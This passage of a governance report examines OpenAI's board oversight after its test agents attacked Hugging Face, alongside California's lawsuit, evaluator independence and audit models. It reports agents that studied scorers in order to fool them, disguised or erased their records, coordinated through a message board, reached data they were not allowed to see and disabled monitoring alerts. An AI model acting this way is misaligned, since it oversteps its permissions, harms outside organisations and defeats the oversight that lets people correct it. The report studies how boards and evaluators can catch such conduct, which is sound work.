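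The difference in emphasis would matter to a director. If a model steals answers, its score is too high, and the company can block the source and repeat the test. Agents that study the scorer in order to fool it are working against the first step in reporting to the board. About 7% of the records that the researchers evaluated contained places where an agent had disguised its own actions, though all the cases were small. OpenAI also describes agents trying to erase or alter their records. So the manipulation of evidence that Anthropic warns developers about had already happened at OpenAI, on a small scale.

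OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The outside researchers were not asked to test that claim, and later evidence makes it harder to accept. In September, Not For Private Gain quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI has since told California that it lost control of agents more than 80 times.

The researchers set out the limits of their work unusually frankly:

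- OpenAI chose the period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. By the researchers' own account it ran from 26 June, but nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later.
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside their remit, and so were the earlier incidents in training. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.
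- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. They say that, except where they note it, this cost them nothing important to their conclusions.
- They handed much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.
- They worried that harsh findings might put companies off inviting outsiders in future, and this influenced some of their choices in drafting. They stand by their conclusions.

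A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets when investigating an American plane crash. This is a fair description of what was missing, although OpenAI gave the researchers more than a thousand unredacted records and twice invited them back. The second time, it provided a fuller set of records after they had pointed out gaps.

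The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains almost nothing about the staff. No independent person has published an account of who at OpenAI knew what. The security firm CrowdStrike checked the company's main findings, but OpenAI had hired it to help its lawyers, and companies can often keep such work confidential.

### The committee before and after the attack

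When Kolter testified about his committee's two delays on 12 May, he had no way of knowing that an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs left a note that same day asking whether any other agent had a missing file.

The committee's usual work would not have alerted it to the problem either, because that work centres on releases and the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general also let the committee oversee model development, but for a model not meant for release, it depends on management to raise a concern or on its own members to ask.

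It is not publicly known whether anyone raised a concern. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures to contain agents, and OpenAI does not seem to have answered the question since. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. In the technical report, OpenAI says the investigation and repairs went through its "established safety governance processes", then describes the committee's general role. There is no public information on what the members asked, whether they read the agents' records themselves, or whether they changed anything in the plan.

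This investigation is harder for the committee to oversee than a launch because its members would be reviewing their own response if executives told them about the compromised server. Christiano, who joined the committee in September, is the only member known to have had no part in any such response. If executives didn't tell the committee, its members are well placed to find out why.

### Faster alarms, and no rule for directors

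On 18 August OpenAI announced a new monitoring system. According to *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026), software flags suspicious activity and passes it to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something. Monitoring is now compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or reinforcement learning.

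A second 30-minute limit is more important. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within that time that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. This rule would have made pausing the default on 27 June, when the staff on call apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misaligned models to its plan for AI safety incidents. The procedure has four parts:

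1. Levels of severity, with a list of the behaviour that staff must escalate at each level.
2. Steps for passing on alerts from monitors and from employees.
3. A list of the teams that must take part, so that security staff and alignment researchers see the same incident.
4. Rules on who may pause work, notify outsiders affected by an incident, and approve a restart.

This addresses the failures of May to July and should mean that executives hear of a similar problem within hours, but none of the four parts sets a deadline for telling directors. The fourth part would be the obvious place for one, because the decision to resume testing on 7 July was the last good opportunity to prevent the attack. OpenAI could require staff to notify the committee before restarting any test that had ended in a serious incident.

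The company's published rule for telling the public is more definite. In a framework of 16 September, OpenAI promised to lean towards disclosing incidents of this kind "even when significance is uncertain", according to The Standard's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. A similar rule for the committee would have covered both the sighting in late May and the decision on 27 June, since staff did not realise how much either mattered. The directors would have had little extra to read, as even if all 80 losses of control had happened in a single year, they would have received about three short notes a fortnight.

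Any such rule still works only if the monitoring raises an alert. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A director should therefore ask how the company would know if a week had passed without alerts because an agent had disabled the monitoring.

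### Australia's Medicare data

While agents were exchanging notes in June, OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. The case involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly discovered the access in August and told the Australian government in September. The access came up again in California's lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state also alleges unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

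The two delays have different causes. Between June and August, OpenAI apparently did not know, just as it did not know about Hugging Face until 20 July. It found many older incidents only when it reviewed millions of records after the attack. Between August and September it did know, and it could act quickly, having told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Staff may have needed time to work out what the models had seen, and they were examining many incidents at once, but a government can start protecting its citizens' records before anyone has all the facts.

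It is not public whether OpenAI's directors heard in August, in September or from a newspaper. Only a director who heard in August could have asked why the Australian government did not yet know. OpenAI was already facing investigations over Hugging Face, so there was a strong case for telling the committee as soon as staff found out that a second country's government was involved.

### California's lawsuit

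On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His two claims are that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models, and that its testing was a public nuisance. Bonta wants the court to order changes in the company's practices, make it give up any profits from them, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but the order to change its practices is the bigger threat.

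Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

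The complaint also concerns how much OpenAI tells the people who supervise it. It cites more than 80 losses of control, which is more than OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. These come from the company's own incident reports, and not all of them were attacks on outsiders. Bonta says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about them. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes a passage of the complaint alleging that the company responded to his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, which the October dismissals will have made easier to believe.

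OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer had found. He cited its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, and said it had cooperated constructively with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models, so OpenAI's complaint about being the only defendant is reasonable, but it does not explain why the state had to go to court over unanswered questions.

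The Foundation is a defendant, and the Safety and Security Committee belongs to its board, but the reported allegations concern testing, public statements and the company's culture, not what any director knew. No public filing seems to show what the directors knew. The suit could reveal it if the state obtains the committee's minutes and the emails that executives sent it, just as Musk's suit produced Kolter's testimony. The directors could check sooner by asking management for the list behind the figure of 80 and counting how many of the incidents had appeared in their own papers at the time.

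### Could anyone have told the board?

The best defence of the directors is that management did not understand what was happening, so it had nothing to tell them. A team that saw agents using a message board in May did not grasp what it meant. Responders who found the message board again in June, and who knew the systems far better than any director, thought the test could continue. The leaders of the July response did not know the message board existed. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of AI agents acting together offensively without permission, and a part-time director could hardly have asked about a kind of event with no known precedent. Only four days passed between the restart and the break-in, so a committee that meets occasionally might not have discussed the matter in time.

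However, boards have reporting systems because staff do not always see what is important. The Blue Bell court criticised directors who let managers decide whether to report food safety issues to them. OpenAI's directors knew, or should have known, that the company was testing models it rated High in cybersecurity with safeguards switched off. Even without foreseeing a swarm of agents, they could have asked who was watching those tests and what would lead someone to alert the committee. By the summer of 2026 the committee had existed for two years, and its member Kolter could have understood the answers.

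The defence is convincing up to 26 June, weaker from the next day, and no longer holds by 5 July, when responders had a fact that needed no interpretation. They could have written to Kolter that Sunday: "Someone, probably our own test agents, has taken administrator control of an internal server. We are rebuilding it and plan to restart the tests on Tuesday. We don't know why it happened." (The wording is invented.) He would probably have asked whether anyone who studied the models' behaviour had looked at it. That question might have led to the team that had seen the message board in May, and the tests might have stayed off for another week.

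Who is to blame for the missing note depends on facts that OpenAI has kept private. If the committee had never asked to be told when agents escaped their test environments, the directors failed to set up the most basic part of their oversight. If it had asked and staff did not comply, management failed. If somebody did write to the committee on 5 July, its members let the tests resume.

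## Outside technical advisers and evaluators for boards

By the end of July 2026, outside researchers were at OpenAI reading the agents' records. They could have told the Safety and Security Committee what the staff on call had missed, but they were working under terms OpenAI set. Experts give directors a second view of the evidence only if the experts don't depend on the executives who supplied the first one. Their independence depends on who chooses them, who reads their draft and who can end their work.

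| Arrangement | Who chooses the expert | Who reads the full findings first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to the board | Directors | Directors | Alphabet's risk committee may hire one without asking management |
| Internal audit team | Management employs the team, and a board committee oversees it | The committee and senior management | The head of internal audit at Alphabet, who meets the chair of the audit committee every quarter |
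| Evaluator that management brings in | Executives | Executives and their staff | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Evaluator embedded under a public promise | Executives, who have to answer for the choice in public | The staff who ask for redactions | METR's team inside Anthropic |

### Three lines of defence

Large banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups, which risk managers call the three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, applied the idea to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

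1. Researchers and product teams build the models, so they own the risks and manage them day to day.
2. Specialists in risk, compliance, law or safety set rules for the builders, advise them and challenge their decisions. They still work for senior management.
3. Internal auditors check whether the builders and the specialists are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

Schuett expected the model to expose risks that nobody was covering, make risk management more effective and help directors oversee executives. The Hugging Face attack strengthens his point about gaps, because no single team at OpenAI was responsible for agents that misbehaved without breaking anything obvious. An auditor who listed each of the company's risks and who was in charge of it might have found that gap.

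In a later article, Schuett argued that developers of the most advanced models need an internal audit team. The team would tell directors how well the company's safety practices work, and employees could take concerns to it. He conceded that audits slow work down, that management can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on how good the auditors are.

For the hypothetical model that scored 31 on practice break-ins, an internal auditor could trace the green square in the board paper back through the executives' summary and the two-page note to the forty-page report. The auditor would not need hacking skills to see that the evaluators' doubts had been lost along the way. But if the model's true success rate was 55%, comparing documents would not reveal it, and someone would have to test the model again.

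The three lines of defence model also has a mixed record in banking, where it originated. Many banks used it before the 2008 crisis and took ruinous risks anyway. Arndorfer and Minto, whom Schuett cites, proposed a fourth line of outside auditors and bank supervisors.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have described an internal audit team that checks its safety work for the board. The internal teams that the White House Accord calls for by 31 December could do this, but only if each team's head can go to the board committee without an executive's permission.

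### What financial auditors have

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed whom the auditor of a listed company answers to:

- The board's audit committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, who reports directly to the committee.
- The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company has to pay for them.
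- The auditor may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting.
- The auditor must tell the committee about accounting treatments it discussed with management and about corrections that management decided not to make.
- Executives may not mislead the auditor.

The rule about declined corrections would transfer especially well to AI. An evaluator with a similar duty might write to the committee, "We asked for another month of elicitation and management said no," which directors could act on without understanding the test.

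Other parts of financial auditing would be harder to copy. Accountants have settled standards for measuring a company's profit, and a public board inspects their firms. No comparable standard defines a good test for dangerous abilities in AI models. Auditors miss problems even with accounting standards and inspections, as when KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank failed.

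One attempt to build an AI version comes from AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding paper has 47 co-authors and defines four levels of assurance. It argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to the company's private information. That argument concerns access, not who receives the auditors' findings.

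### Who received the findings

When OpenAI set up its safety committee in May 2024, it named two outside experts it would consult: Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency who was already advising OpenAI, and John Carlin, a former senior Justice Department official. The committee could use them, but they were advisers to the company rather than to the committee itself. Both were security experts, better placed to judge whether a spy could steal a model than whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

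Most outside work since then has examined models or reports about them, and the results have gone to the company first.

| Work | Who received the full findings | Who decided what the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| Joyce's and Carlin's advice, from 2024 | OpenAI and presumably its committee | OpenAI, which does not seem to have published any of it |
| US government tests of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI published its own account |
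| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, spring 2026 | Each developer got a private report on itself | METR wrote the public report; developers approved any use of their private evidence |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2026 | Anthropic | METR published its own text |

The government tests began with agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would get access to major models before and after release and suggest safety improvements to the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the government's experts found two security flaws in ChatGPT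 Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought them useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. The experts didn't depend on OpenAI for funding, but their agreement is with the company, and the public accounts mention no report to its directors.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out terms for outside testers. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays them in money or subsidised computing, never makes payment depend on the result, and reads drafts only to catch confidential or risky details. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications team both had to approve the text. The communications team's involvement suggests that the review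 may have gone beyond protecting trade secrets.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show what an outsider can add. For the first review of 2026, Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so METR (2026) could comment on what the public version left out. The second review examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The conclusion may still be right, but directors who had read only Anthropic's report would not have known that qualified readers found its argument unconvincing.

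The review also had limits. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on private evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used its models. METR had seen some of this evidence, but states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

These reviews have also come late. METR published its criticism of the February report on 8 May. According to its list of updates, it published two reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report. Anthropic may have read the comments sooner, but a director who waited for the published reviews would not have had them for most of the autumn.

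For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Each company then received a private report, which could be more useful to its directors than anything METR published. The companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose, though METR (2026) says they had no editorial control. A director of Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI's business could ask for the company's private report under section 220(d), and Alphabet's risk committee could demand Google's under its charter.

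### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies should let outside evaluators work inside them and publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". The companies then had to negotiate contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed people, that as of 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October.

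Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the account left out some of the company's discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer decides what is confidential, it can use such a clause to block findings without a right to approve the whole report.

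By December the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator | Inside | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six staff | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's own practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
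| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Testing models and whether they behave as intended | Terms still unsettled in October |
| Apollo Research, six staff for four months | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Can talk freely only to approved employees |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
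| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | Quality of tests done after training | Cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysing models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to the September promises than anything at OpenAI. METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic told its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information.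 METR's staff can't see model architecture, which could be an important limit because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning it writes down where monitors can read it.

None of OpenAI's four separate agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out, and an internal auditor would check that first. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team, and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds that include security and intellectual property. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to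 deepen its relationships with assessors.

Some of the terms are better than the critics acknowledge. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to cut a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results influence decisions to release models, the subject on which the committee most needs an outside opinion.

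### Speaking to directors alone

Neither company appears to have promised that an embedded evaluator can meet directors without executives present, or that the evaluator's unedited report will go to the board. The argument since September has been almost entirely about publication. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Reuters' summary of the proposal does not mention directors either.

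The public and the directors will both eventually read the redacted version, but the directors have a better claim to what was removed. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. A committee chair who read about a refusal would want to know what the statement was, and Apollo might not be free to say. Apollo's agreement also requires its assessors to involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches them. It is unclear whether this rule would cover a call from Kolter or Christiano, who are not employees.

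Anthropic's position is a little better, because its trustees must approve the reviewers of Risk Reports and can ask for a private review. METR's team could also presumably write to Hastings or Narasimhan, much as an employee could. As a director, Narasimhan could also invite the six researchers to the safety and risk committee without waiting for a letter, ask the executives to leave for half an hour, and find out which documents METR had requested but not received.

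An agreement could settle all of this with three terms. The evaluator would send its draft to the committee's chair on the same day it sent it to management, it could speak to any director at any time, and management could not end the contract without the committee's consent. None of these terms would reveal secrets to a competitor.

### Money, people and secrets

Evaluators depend on the companies they judge. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR accepts access and computing credit from developers but takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, and Anthropic later gave it more access despite its criticism of the company's February report. METR's main weakness is its dependence on access. Its researchers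 admitted that, while drafting the Hugging Face report, they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again.

Commercial evaluators have more business at stake. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for Faculty's work, that the two already run a joint business group, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Sarbanes-Oxley would forbid many relationships of this kind between a company and its financial auditor. In September a group of evaluators published an open letter, since signed by more than 200 researchers, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A board should not count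 either Faculty or Goodfire as its independent check, though both may still do excellent technical work.

If a board committee chose and paid the evaluator, the evaluator would not have to please the people whose work it judged, though the money would still come from the company, as it does in financial auditing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still lacks "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

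The shortage of people is harder to fix. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. Security vendors have services to sell, but METR's workload supports his point. It published at least ten assessments of OpenAI, Anthropic or their models between March and early November, so directors at both companies rely on the same few people and will miss whatever those people overlook.

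A commentary in Fortune (August 2026) argued that most safety expertise sits inside the developers, and that compulsory outside checks would create a separate profession. That seems right over five or ten years, but a committee that meets next month would do better to hire one good evaluator for itself than to wait for a profession to form. Developers could also make the shortage of evaluators worse, since one measure they have discussed would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

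That measure responds to the fear of leaks, which is reasonable when an evaluator can see unreleased models and training methods. METR (2026) says it tests and audits its own security at least once a year and gets continuing feedback from outside experts. Attackers still stole a key to publicly available models in 2026 and later that year probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Another proposal is for the developer's employees to watch the evaluators while they work. This would protect secrets but would prevent evaluators from talking privately with a worried engineer.

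The risk of leaks justifies some control over what evaluators publish, but it is a poor reason to control what they tell directors, who already have a right to the company's secrets and a duty to keep them.

### Advisers as cover

An adviser might also make directors lazier. Because section 141(e) protects directors who rely on experts, a board could hire a respected one, receive a mild report and stop asking questions.

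The protection requires good faith, so a frank adviser is risky for directors who want only legal cover. Suppose the adviser writes that there is a one in four chance the model could exceed the limit of 50 on practice break-ins, and the board approves the launch without discussing it. The directors could no longer argue that nobody had told them, and a stockholder bringing a Caremark claim could use the board's own papers to argue that they had consciously ignored a warning.

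Accountability then depends on the adviser putting the doubt in writing and the board keeping the document where stockholders can request it. If the adviser works for the company's lawyers, as CrowdStrike did after the Hugging Face attack, the report may stay confidential. A committee that wants to be accountable for its decisions should hire the adviser itself and record the advice in its minutes.
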